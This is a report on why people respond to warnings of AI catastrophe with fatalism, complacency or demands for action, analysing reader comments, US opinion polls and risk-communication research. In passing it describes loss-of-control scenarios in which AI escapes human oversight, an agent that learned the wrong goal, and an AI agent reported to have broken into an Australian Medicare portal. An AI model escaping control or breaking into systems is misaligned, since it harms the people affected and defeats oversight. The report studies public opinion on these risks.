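# Why people who hear that AI could cause a catastrophe respond with fatalism, complacency or demands for action

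## What are the three responses, and which beliefs separate them?

People who hear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe tend to respond with fatalism, complacency or demands for action. Fatalists think that the danger is real but that nobody can do anything about it. Complacent people think that the danger is too small, too distant or too well handled to need action. People who demand action think that the danger is real and that people can still reduce it, so they want governments or companies to act. In this report, "fatalism" and "complacency" describe beliefs without criticising them, and either view could turn out to be right.

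All three responses appear among the reader comments in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, an article that followed a poll on the science news site in September 2025. Two readers were fatalistic. One wrote, "It is too late, thank God I am old," and another thought everyone knew that "there's no shoving that genie back in the bottle". A reader who found the fears overblown wrote that every emerging technology has its naysayers and that "AI is no different". Another did not discuss whether catastrophe was likely, but proposed a heavy tax on language models (the systems behind chatbots) whose makers keep the inner workings private, and a progressive tax on training the larger models.

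When the article appeared, 1,787 readers had voted. Of them, 46% wanted to stop AI development now because the risks were too great, and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought the question did not matter because AI would never surpass human intelligence and escape control. Live Science did not report what the remaining 10% chose.

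These figures describe only the readers of a science site who saw the poll and chose to vote. The invitation was hardly neutral, since Afifi-Sabet's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* asked whether to stop AI before it became powerful enough "to potentially snuff us out". Only surveys of a representative sample can show how common each view is. Three quarters of the voters chose to stop or delay AI, yet Live Science reported that most of the commenters thought it was already too late even for delay. Perhaps different readers voted and commented, or perhaps some wanted a halt but thought it was impossible.

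### What the warnings describe

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction. One route to it is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon. The other is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review produced with the help of more than 100 experts, defines this as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this can happen only if the systems have abilities that could undermine human control, they tend to use those abilities that way, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to carry out financial transactions.

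Alignment concerns the tendency. An AI system is aligned if it uses its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Developers cannot program alignment in directly, because they train a system on examples and feedback, and it may learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The mistake was harmless there, but the same kind of error in a far more capable system could do serious harm.

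Bengio and colleagues call alignment "an open scientific problem" and report that experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Both the members of the public who are unconcerned by the warning and those who are frightened by it therefore have some experts who agree with them.

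The *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it should be for pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

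The sentence presents a danger as a priority, but includes no measure for reducing it and no reason to think one would succeed. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, supplied some of this in the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called for global action and pointed out that countries had already cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. But anyone who read only the sentence had to fill in the rest from what they already believed about governments, technology and their own influence.

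### The four beliefs behind support for a measure

Suppose that a campaign asks a voter to support an international limit on the size of AI systems. For that support to make sense to the voter as a way of preventing a catastrophe, she has to believe four things:

1. The danger is real.
2. Some measure, here the limit, would reduce it.
3. Governments could adopt the measure and keep to it.
4. Her own support counts for something.

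A person can doubt any one of these beliefs and still hold the others. She may be sure that the limit would work if every country respected it, but also that no country will. Or she may think that governments could agree on it under enough pressure, but that her letter adds none.

Researchers on risk communication have names for most of these beliefs. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, starts with threat perception, which is how likely and how severe a person thinks a danger is. Response efficacy is the belief that a measure would reduce the danger if someone carried it out, and self-efficacy is the belief that one is personally able to do what the message asks. In Witte's example, a person may consider skin cancer a serious risk, trust sunscreen to prevent it, and feel able to put it on. Someone who accepts the risk but sees no effective remedy thinks instead that "it's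 too late for me", which is nearly what the Live Science reader wrote about AI.

A person can apply sunscreen alone, but no private precaution protects anybody from an AI catastrophe. The measures that might do so need laws, treaties or the consent of large companies, so collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring a measure about, also matters. *From collective efficacy and negative emotions toward management and conservation of wetlands* gives the example of farmers who believe that their joint efforts can stop the destruction of a wetland. For AI, the opposite conviction is often an inevitability belief, like the one in the remark about the genie, that development will go ahead whatever anyone decides.

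According to *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of the 2017 March for Science, self-efficacy refers to people's beliefs about their ability to take specific actions, which in politics include signing petitions, contacting officials and attending rallies. Most people can sign a petition, but their signature may make no difference, and the fourth belief requires both ability and results. Researchers do not always separate the two. *Tipping points ahead?*, a study of reactions to climate predictions, measured self-efficacy by agreement with statements such as "My individual actions will contribute to a solution of the climate crisis", which is about results rather than ability. Psychologists have called this belief in results both "self-efficacy" and "response efficacy", as *Coaching for a Sustainability Transition* points out. A low self-efficacy score in a survey can thus mean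 "I couldn't do it" or "I could, but it wouldn't help", and readers have to check the question to know which. Witte's narrower definition, which covers only ability, avoids this confusion.

For each response, the table lists the belief that people lack when they respond that way. Fatalism takes up three rows because lacking any one of three beliefs is enough to produce it.

| Response | Missing belief | Term for the belief | What such a person might think |
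|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The danger is real | Threat perception | Every new technology scares people at first |
| Fatalism | Some measure would reduce it | Response efficacy | No rule will hold something cleverer than we are |
| Fatalism | Governments could adopt the measure and keep to it | Collective efficacy | If we stop, another country will carry on |
| Fatalism | One's own support counts | Self-efficacy, plus the belief that the act has an effect | Nobody in power listens to me |
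| Demand for action | None | | Tax the largest models |

Complacency and fatalism look the same from outside, since neither the complacent person nor the fatalist writes to a legislator. But people who don't act are often not indifferent. Hamann, Wullenkord and colleagues (2024) note in *Believing That We Can Change Our World for the Better* that many people fail to act together against climate change or social inequality because they feel that they or their group cannot make a difference. The two groups also need different arguments. Better evidence of the danger addresses a complacent person's doubt, but it doesn't show a fatalist, who already accepts the danger, any way to avert it.

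### Two meanings of "too hard"

Fatalists often say that the problem is too hard, by which they may mean that nobody will find out how to align very capable AI systems before somebody builds them. This technical claim depends on how research goes and how much time it has. They may instead mean that countries and companies, because they are rivals, will not agree to slow down or will break any agreement they make. This political claim depends on incentives and on whether anyone could enforce a deal.

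Some people accept the technical claim but reject the political one. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* presents AI as bound to become "inscrutable and uncontrollable", and therefore calls for a halt to development. Despair about the engineering is its main argument for political action, since a halt does not require anyone to have solved alignment.

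The opposite combination occurs too. One of the Live Science commenters described AI as an international arms race in which the knowledge was already out, and concluded that "there's not a good way to stop it", but also wrote that "safeguards are necessary". This person has given up on halting AI but still hopes to make it less harmful, so calling the response fatalism would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

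Rejecting both claims does not always lead people to demand action, either. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes one dissenter who thought that AI, being man-made, "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". This respondent was complacent because they thought the technical problem was so easy that no danger remained.

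The firmest fatalists accept both claims, and expect neither a technical solution nor extra time to look for one. Whether it follows that nothing can help is a question of logic, separate from what people believe. Many short remarks leave it unclear which claim is meant. "It is too late", for example, could refer to the engineering, the politics or both.

### People who fit none of the three

Some opinions do not fit the table, and an older scheme from health research includes one of these cases. *Perceived risk and efficacy beliefs as motivators of change* (2003) sorted people by how much risk they saw and how much they thought they could do about it. High risk with high efficacy made a person "responsive", high risk with low efficacy led to "avoidance", and low risk with low efficacy to "indifference". These correspond roughly to demand for action, fatalism and complacency. The remaining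 group, called "proactive", does not fit the table because its members saw little risk but thought they could do a lot about it.

Some people want action on AI even though they don't fear a catastrophe. One respondent quoted by Rethink Priorities did not believe in a risk of extinction but still wanted AI to be "carefully used and monitored". Another thought that risk was overblown and worried far more about governments using AI against their own citizens. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 25% of American adults had little or no concern that AI could threaten human survival, but 86% of all adults supported compulsory independent safety standards, so at least 11% must have held both views. They may want rules against fraud, surveillance or unreliability. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that someone fears a catastrophe.

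The opposite case is the person who expects the worst and backs a ban anyway. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority of Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, while 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. At least one respondent in seven must have held both opinions. The two are compatible because a person can think a pause ought to happen without predicting that it will. Answering a survey also takes almost no effort, so the fourth belief, that one's own support counts, hardly affects the answer. That belief matters much more when people are asked to give up a Saturday for a march.

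Some people believe AI's course is inevitable without being fatalists. "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes," wrote another respondent in the Rethink Priorities survey, who complained that people dwell on the gloom and forget the advantages. This person agrees with the fatalist that nobody can steer AI, but is cheerful about it because they don't sense danger. Other comments are hard to classify at all. One follower of Live Science on Instagram recalled the dire predictions people made about electricity, usually the start of an argument for staying calm, but then added that most of them had come true.

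Some of these difficulties disappear once we know which danger and which measure a person has in mind. Someone can be complacent about extinction but alarmed about AI-assisted fraud. Someone else can think that a worldwide halt is hopeless but compulsory testing is achievable, and sign a petition for the testing.

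## How many people hold each view?

In September 2026 people inside the leading AI companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and within three weeks several pollsters had asked Americans about AI and its dangers. Unlike the Live Science vote, these polls used samples meant to represent the adult population. Most people see some danger, and most want rules. The polls are much less informative about fatalism, because people can want a rule without expecting it to work.

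### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). His post accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives", as Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) also reported.

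The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Jacob Coxon. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at "more than ten per cent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The headline of Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon and moved the date up to 2030, although the article itself credited Hubinger and gave the period as ten years.

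The heads of the companies then asked for a slower pace. SmarterArticles reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September in favour of deliberately pacing the growth of AI's abilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump had pushed back because he feared China would gain an advantage. Asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, Trump replied, "No, I don't have any," and said that he worried about America failing to "win AI". Two days later he spoke of concerns about things "that won't happen".

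The executives' appeals proposed a measure to address the danger, which the one-sentence statement of 2023 had not done. Trump gave the public two separate reasons to reject it: extinction won't happen, and China would pull ahead. The first gives people who believe it grounds for complacency, while those who believe the second may still be frightened and may conclude that nobody can risk slowing down.

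### What the pollsters found

Public First polled about 2,000 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total of 63% appeared in headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates this result, since about two fifths of that majority chose "moderate" and the poll measured how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it. About half the respondents thought that the AI leaders who issued the warnings genuinely believed them.

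In its poll of 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac also asked whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm themselves. Humans using AI worried 52% more, and AI agents 33%. Many of those who fear for human survival may therefore have a malicious person in mind instead of a machine that has escaped control.

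Support for rules was even higher. In the same poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, with 9% opposed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

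The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of these, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. Around eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

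Pollsters got different answers on whether development should stop. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% favoured carrying on. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported as its headline finding that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. Quinnipiac's question helps to explain the difference, because it offered four options. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

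When a poll offers only a choice between pausing AI and carrying on, many people who would like it to go more slowly probably choose the pause. When they can also choose "slow down", the share who want a stop falls to three in ten. Many of the 64% who backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier may also have wanted only a slowdown. Majorities for a pause are good evidence that people dislike the present pace, but weaker evidence that most of them want a halt.

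### Why estimates of the same fear run from 27% to 73%

Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest of several recent figures for fear of extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the survey with the lowest, in which the magazine The Argument found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 poll by Yahoo News and YouGov, 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from around the same time, 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, 41% were concerned and 45% were not.

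| Poll | Date | What the share believed or felt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov (SmarterArticles) | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
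| Politico/Public First (SmarterArticles) | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Sampling error, the chance variation from questioning a few thousand people instead of everybody, is only two or three points in these polls, so it cannot explain a 46-point gap. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

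The same person could count as unworried in one poll and worried in the other. Hubinger estimates the chance that AI kills everyone at somewhat more than 10%. That does not make extinction likely in the ordinary sense of the word, so he might well fall outside the 27% in The Argument's poll. But he would surely choose at least "moderate" in Politico's, because a one-in-ten chance of everybody dying is an enormous risk.

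Another problem is that some people use "concerned" to mean that they expect something to happen, while others mean that it would be terrible if it did, however improbable it is. To count towards Quinnipiac's 73%, a person also need only be somewhat concerned that systems which don't exist yet "could potentially" pose a threat. The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans who expect to die because of AI.

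Wording does not explain all the differences between polls. The Argument and Yahoo News both asked what people thought was likely, yet one got 27% and the other 53%. The Argument surveyed registered voters while Yahoo News surveyed all adults, and "destroy humanity" may make people think of a ruined civilisation as well as extinction, but neither difference seems large enough to double the figure. A pollster's position on AI does not predict the result either. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group, yet its figure is among the lowest.

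*P(doom) Versus AI Optimism* (2025), by the Princeton psychologists Guingrich and Graziano, found that extreme pessimism about AI was uncommon. Most of the apparent conflict with the September polls disappears when the most extreme answers are compared instead of the totals. Only 17% of Politico's respondents thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. The majorities of 63% and 73% depend on people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat", and someone can give those answers while also expecting AI to do a lot of good. In a CBS News poll, for example, Americans were optimistic about what AI would do for science, though most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

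All these polls questioned Americans, so they say nothing about how common the three responses are in other countries.

### What changed after the warnings

SmarterArticles concludes that the warnings "did move the numbers", and compares Yahoo News's 53% from October 2025 with Politico's 63% from September 2026. That comparison is unreliable because Yahoo News asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, while Politico asked how great the risk was. Politico's figure therefore includes people who saw a moderate risk but might not have called the outcome likely. Counting only those who thought it almost certain or saw a significant risk reduces Politico's figure to 37%, which would be a fall instead of a rise. Neither comparison can show whether opinion changed, because that requires asking the same question twice.

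Quinnipiac has asked Americans more than once whether AI will do more good or harm in their daily lives. In September 2026, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. Opinion had shifted before March. In April 2025 the figures were 44% and 38%, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Quinnipiac's results. Answers about daily life might not reflect a new fear of extinction, since the two have little to do with each other.

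Demands for regulation also came before the warnings. The share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% of respondents to a May YouGov poll for The Economist thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure four months later was 64%. The polls had different pollsters and samples, so the lower figure does not show that people had calmed down, but it does make it hard to argue that Coxon and Hubinger created the public's unease about pace. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered them. The institute campaigns for such policies and chose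 the alternatives, so its result deserves some caution, but Quinnipiac's 86% is consistent with it.

The clearest change in fear of extinction happened over a longer period and differs by ideology. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. With only two dates to compare, we can't tell how much of the rise among liberals came from the September warnings, or whether Trump's dismissal of them kept the conservatives' figure down.

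Other questions show a similar gap between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans, in a poll conducted on 18–21 September. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

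The parties are much closer on what the government should do. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans made human control of AI a high priority. Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania professor who works with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking" when Americans are divided on almost everything else. So Republicans appear more complacent about how bad things could get, but almost as willing to have the government guard against it.

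### How many people are worried and want action?

Quinnipiac's figures limit how many people can have given up on policy. In its sample, 73% are concerned about human survival and 86% support compulsory safety standards, which leaves 14% who oppose the standards or have no opinion. Even if that entire 14% is concerned about survival, at least 59% of the sample is concerned and still supports the standards.

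At least 59% of adults are therefore both concerned and in favour of standards, and the figure could be as high as 73%. At least four in five of those who are concerned support the standards. So do more than six in ten of the 38% who were very concerned, or at least 24% of all adults, although the most frightened might be expected to despair more than others. By the same method, since 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least half of all adults wanted this and were concerned about survival.

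These limits also mean that at most 14% of adults reject standards, and that 14% includes both fatalists who see no point in standards and complacent people who see no need for them. Only 9% oppose standards outright, and some of them may be neither fatalistic nor complacent. For example, they may think standards would be too weak and want a ban.

Complacency is easier to find in the answers about danger. A quarter of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no concern about human survival. But by the calculation in the previous section, at least 11 of every 25 people in this group must also support safety standards, so many of them are not complacent about AI in general. These percentages don't show why some people dismiss the larger danger.

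### Why support for a rule is not confidence in it

The Quinnipiac poll does not establish that at least 59% of Americans demand action in the full sense, which includes a belief that action can work. Quinnipiac asked whether people supported standards, but not whether they thought standards would prevent a catastrophe, Congress would pass them or companies would obey them. A person who thinks that standards have one chance in a hundred of helping can still sensibly say yes, because even a small chance is worth having and saying yes to a pollster takes no effort.

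The question did mention a drawback, slower development, but most respondents would not see that as a loss to themselves, and some would welcome it. Answers were less one-sided when Napolitan News Service (2026) named a drawback that more people dislike. In March it asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead the world in AI. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation was for 33%, and 23% were not sure. This isn't a direct test of support for safety standards, since a person can see a risk in regulation and still favour it, but it suggests that the very large majorities for rules depend partly on nobody mentioning a rival who might ignore them.

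CBS News (2026) came closer to measuring confidence. Its poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 May asked whether US government policy would make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways. Two thirds thought it probably (47%) or certainly (20%) would not, while 26% thought it probably would and only 6% thought it certainly would.

If opinion stayed roughly the same until September, many people must have wanted rules while expecting the government to fail. The 67% from CBS News and the 86% who supported safety standards add up to 153%, so the two groups would overlap by at least 53%. This is a rough estimate because the polls used different samples four months apart, and the executives' appeals came in between. Even if it is ten points too high, more than two in five adults held both views.

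This is still weaker than fatalism, because CBS News asked what government policy *will* do, while a fatalist also thinks that no policy *could* work. The answers by party suggest that many respondents were thinking about who was in power. The president was a Republican at the time, and 80% of Democrats and 76% of Independents expected government policy to fall short, compared with 47% of Republicans. There is no obvious reason why a belief that AI is ungovernable in principle would differ this much between parties. Many of the pessimistic Democrats may think that a different government could manage it. "Appropriate ways" also covers much more than preventing a catastrophe, so a person could answer no because they expect AI to take jobs or spread false information.

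Distrust of both parties is harder to resolve with an election. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Most people also distrust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in them and only 3% trusted them a lot. Someone who distrusts the companies may conclude that they need strict rules because they won't restrain themselves, or that they will get around any rule.

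### How common is fatalism?

None of these questions was directly about whether it is too late to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they don't show what share of people are fatalists. Each gives only partial evidence, about one belief that a fatalist may lack.

One sign of fatalism is doubt that humans can control very capable AI at all. In the October 2025 survey by Yahoo News and YouGov, 63% of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control. This is a prediction about where things are heading, and people often make such predictions in order to demand a change of course, so it doesn't show that they think control is technically too hard. In the same survey, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, so at least 10% thought AI likely to escape human control but not likely to destroy humanity.

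The closest measure of political fatalism is firm disbelief in the government, which is much rarer than mild disbelief. In a CBS News poll, 20% of people said policy would *certainly* not keep AI use appropriate, including 29% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans. Among people under 30, 23% gave this answer, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. But the under-30s were also the age group most likely to say policy certainly *would* succeed, at 13%, so they were more certain in both directions.

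A person's doubts about their own influence are even harder to see in these results. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press for its story on the AP-NORC survey that he expected driverless trucks to threaten his job, and he mentioned the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, and added, "It's going to evolve." The first remark shows low self-efficacy, and the second shows a belief that AI's progress is inevitable. But someone who talks like this could also tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast and that the government should keep it under human control. The pollster would then count them among the people who demand action. To distinguish fatalists from people who demand action, a pollster would also have to ask whether the government could keep AI under control if it tried, and whether the respondent could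 do anything to make the government more likely to try.

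## Why do some people think there is little to worry about?

Polls show how many people are unworried about an AI catastrophe, but rarely why. The fullest record of their reasons is a 2023 survey in which Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement. Some of those reasons are less plausible now than others. For example, one respondent described AI as "just taking information and rewriting it", which was easier to believe in 2023.

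### What dissenters wrote in 2023

Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They set aside everyone who agreed with the statement, was neutral or had no opinion, which left 342 people, about 31% of the sample. Lance Bush sorted these people's written explanations into themes, and David Moss checked the sorting. A comment could count towards several themes, but only for what it stated outright. For instance, "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a denial of extinction, even if the writer probably meant one.

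| Theme | Share of dissenters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "not a tool that is used for physical harm or extinction" |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% | "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages" |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
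| AI is not capable of harm | 5% | "they don't experience actual emotion" |

Another 2.9% thought the fear came from science fiction. The smaller shares represent very few people, since 8.8% of 342 is about 30.

The most common reason people gave was that AI is less of a threat than other dangers. Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war can still think it dangerous enough to need rules. The statement encouraged such comparisons by naming pandemics and nuclear war, so a differently worded warning might have drawn fewer of them. But many people also brought up climate change, which the statement didn't mention. "The change in environment will make us extinct way way sooner," one wrote.

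Younger dissenters gave this reason much more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%). Half the dissenters were 30 or younger, so the reason was probably more common among these dissenters than it is among unconcerned Americans in general.

The second theme, "AI will not cause extinction", explains little because it mostly restates the disagreement. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may invent a reason when asked. Rebutting that reason would not necessarily change their minds.

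### Which reasons later events have weakened

The remark about Siri fairly described a voice assistant in 2023, but AI has improved enormously since. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites measurements of the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate. That length, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These advances don't show that AI could wipe out humanity, but people who were calm in 2023 because AI was not intelligent enough now need a different reason to be calm.

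The belief that AI "will only do as programed" was already wrong in 2023, since training can teach a system the wrong lesson. It became even harder to defend in 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes the breach as proof that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Korman may be right that a break-in is little evidence about extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that people have AI safely under control.

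AI progress does not refute the claim that AI has no emotions, but the danger does not depend on them. The agent that went to the old spot after researchers moved its coin had no emotions. AI's benefits have grown since 2023, but a technology can be both useful and dangerous. One person who gave benefits as a reason not to worry recognized this, writing that "if it becomes more harmful in the future, that answer would likely change".

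The argument that AI ranks below other dangers has held up best, because it depends on how bad climate change, war and disease are as well as on AI. But some people ranked AI lower because it was "a ways off", and that reason is weaker now.

### From "not yet" to "no need to act now"

Many dissenters wrote that AI was not yet dangerous, as if that meant nobody needed to act yet. Rethink Priorities points out that this conclusion requires further assumptions, which the dissenters may have held without stating them. They have to assume that a warning will let people recognise the danger before it is too late to prevent it, and that there will then be enough time to respond.

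Forecasters' record gives some reason to doubt that a warning will come. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, forecasters with a proven history of success gave AI a 2.3% chance of earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Others did better. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI's next five years has held up surprisingly well, but nobody could know at the time which forecaster to trust.

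An incident also works as a warning only if people recognize it as one. Some people will see an AI agent breaking into a government portal as an early sign of losing control, while Korman sees a familiar kind of security problem. If a more serious incident divides opinion in the same way, it may not lead to any response.

Waiting for a warning is safe only if it comes far enough ahead of the harm to leave time to prepare. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. A government that needs two years to put a law into effect would then be regulating very different systems from the ones that alarmed it. The trend could slow down, though, and task length doesn't measure danger.

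One reasonable argument for waiting is that rules written too early may address the wrong problems. Detailed rules for chatbots written in 2023, for example, would have done little about agents that break into computers. This is a good argument for postponing detailed rules, but a much weaker one for postponing alignment research or the creation of a regulator that could act quickly later.

One dissenter recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Past false alarms are a sensible reason to trust new ones less, but this one offers little reassurance about the computers of 2026, because no computer in 1984 could have destroyed humanity.

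### Proposed psychological causes

Some explanations of complacency concern how people think rather than the reasons they give. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for AI regulation, propose that most people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in every period. Suppose that AI can do a one-hour task today and a two-hour task in four months. Someone who expects the length to grow by an hour every four months will predict ten-hour tasks after three years. If the length keeps doubling, it will reach 512 hours. A person who makes this mistake will find forecasts of very powerful AI within a few years absurd.

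Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments on this bias going back to 1975, including evidence that it affects highly educated people who know about it. These experiments were about exponential growth in general, so applying them to AI is conjecture. Doing so also assumes that AI will keep improving exponentially. If progress levels off, the person who expected steady growth may prove more accurate.

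Their other proposed explanation is that people avoid thoughts of death. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by playing down the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. The evidence again comes from studies of subjects other than AI, such as conversations about cancer care and reactions to advertising. The theory does not fit easily with the large majority who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, although someone can admit concern to a pollster and then avoid thinking about it. In message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction was the theme least likely to mobilise people, but simple disbelief in the message would have produced the same result.

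Trippenbach and colleagues add that people engage less with dangers they haven't experienced. This might help explain why so many dissenters in 2023, who had just lived through a pandemic, ranked AI below pandemics.

A third possible cause is "AI pessimism aversion", which researchers have studied by asking people about AI itself. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) defines it as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. Among the 543 people surveyed, who came from several countries, those who felt strongly that they controlled their own lives (an "internal locus of control") tended to view AI more positively. Pessimism aversion accounted statistically for part of this link. Perhaps people who feel in control of their lives assume that they will cope with AI too.

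However, pessimism aversion overlapped strongly with people's answers to simple questions about whether they viewed AI positively or negatively. It may largely be another name for liking AI, and if so, it can't explain why people like AI. The researchers had also expected people who dislike risk to be less prone to pessimism aversion, but found the two more or less unrelated. And because the study only measured associations, it can't show that a sense of control makes anyone overlook danger.

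### Does a closer date alarm people?

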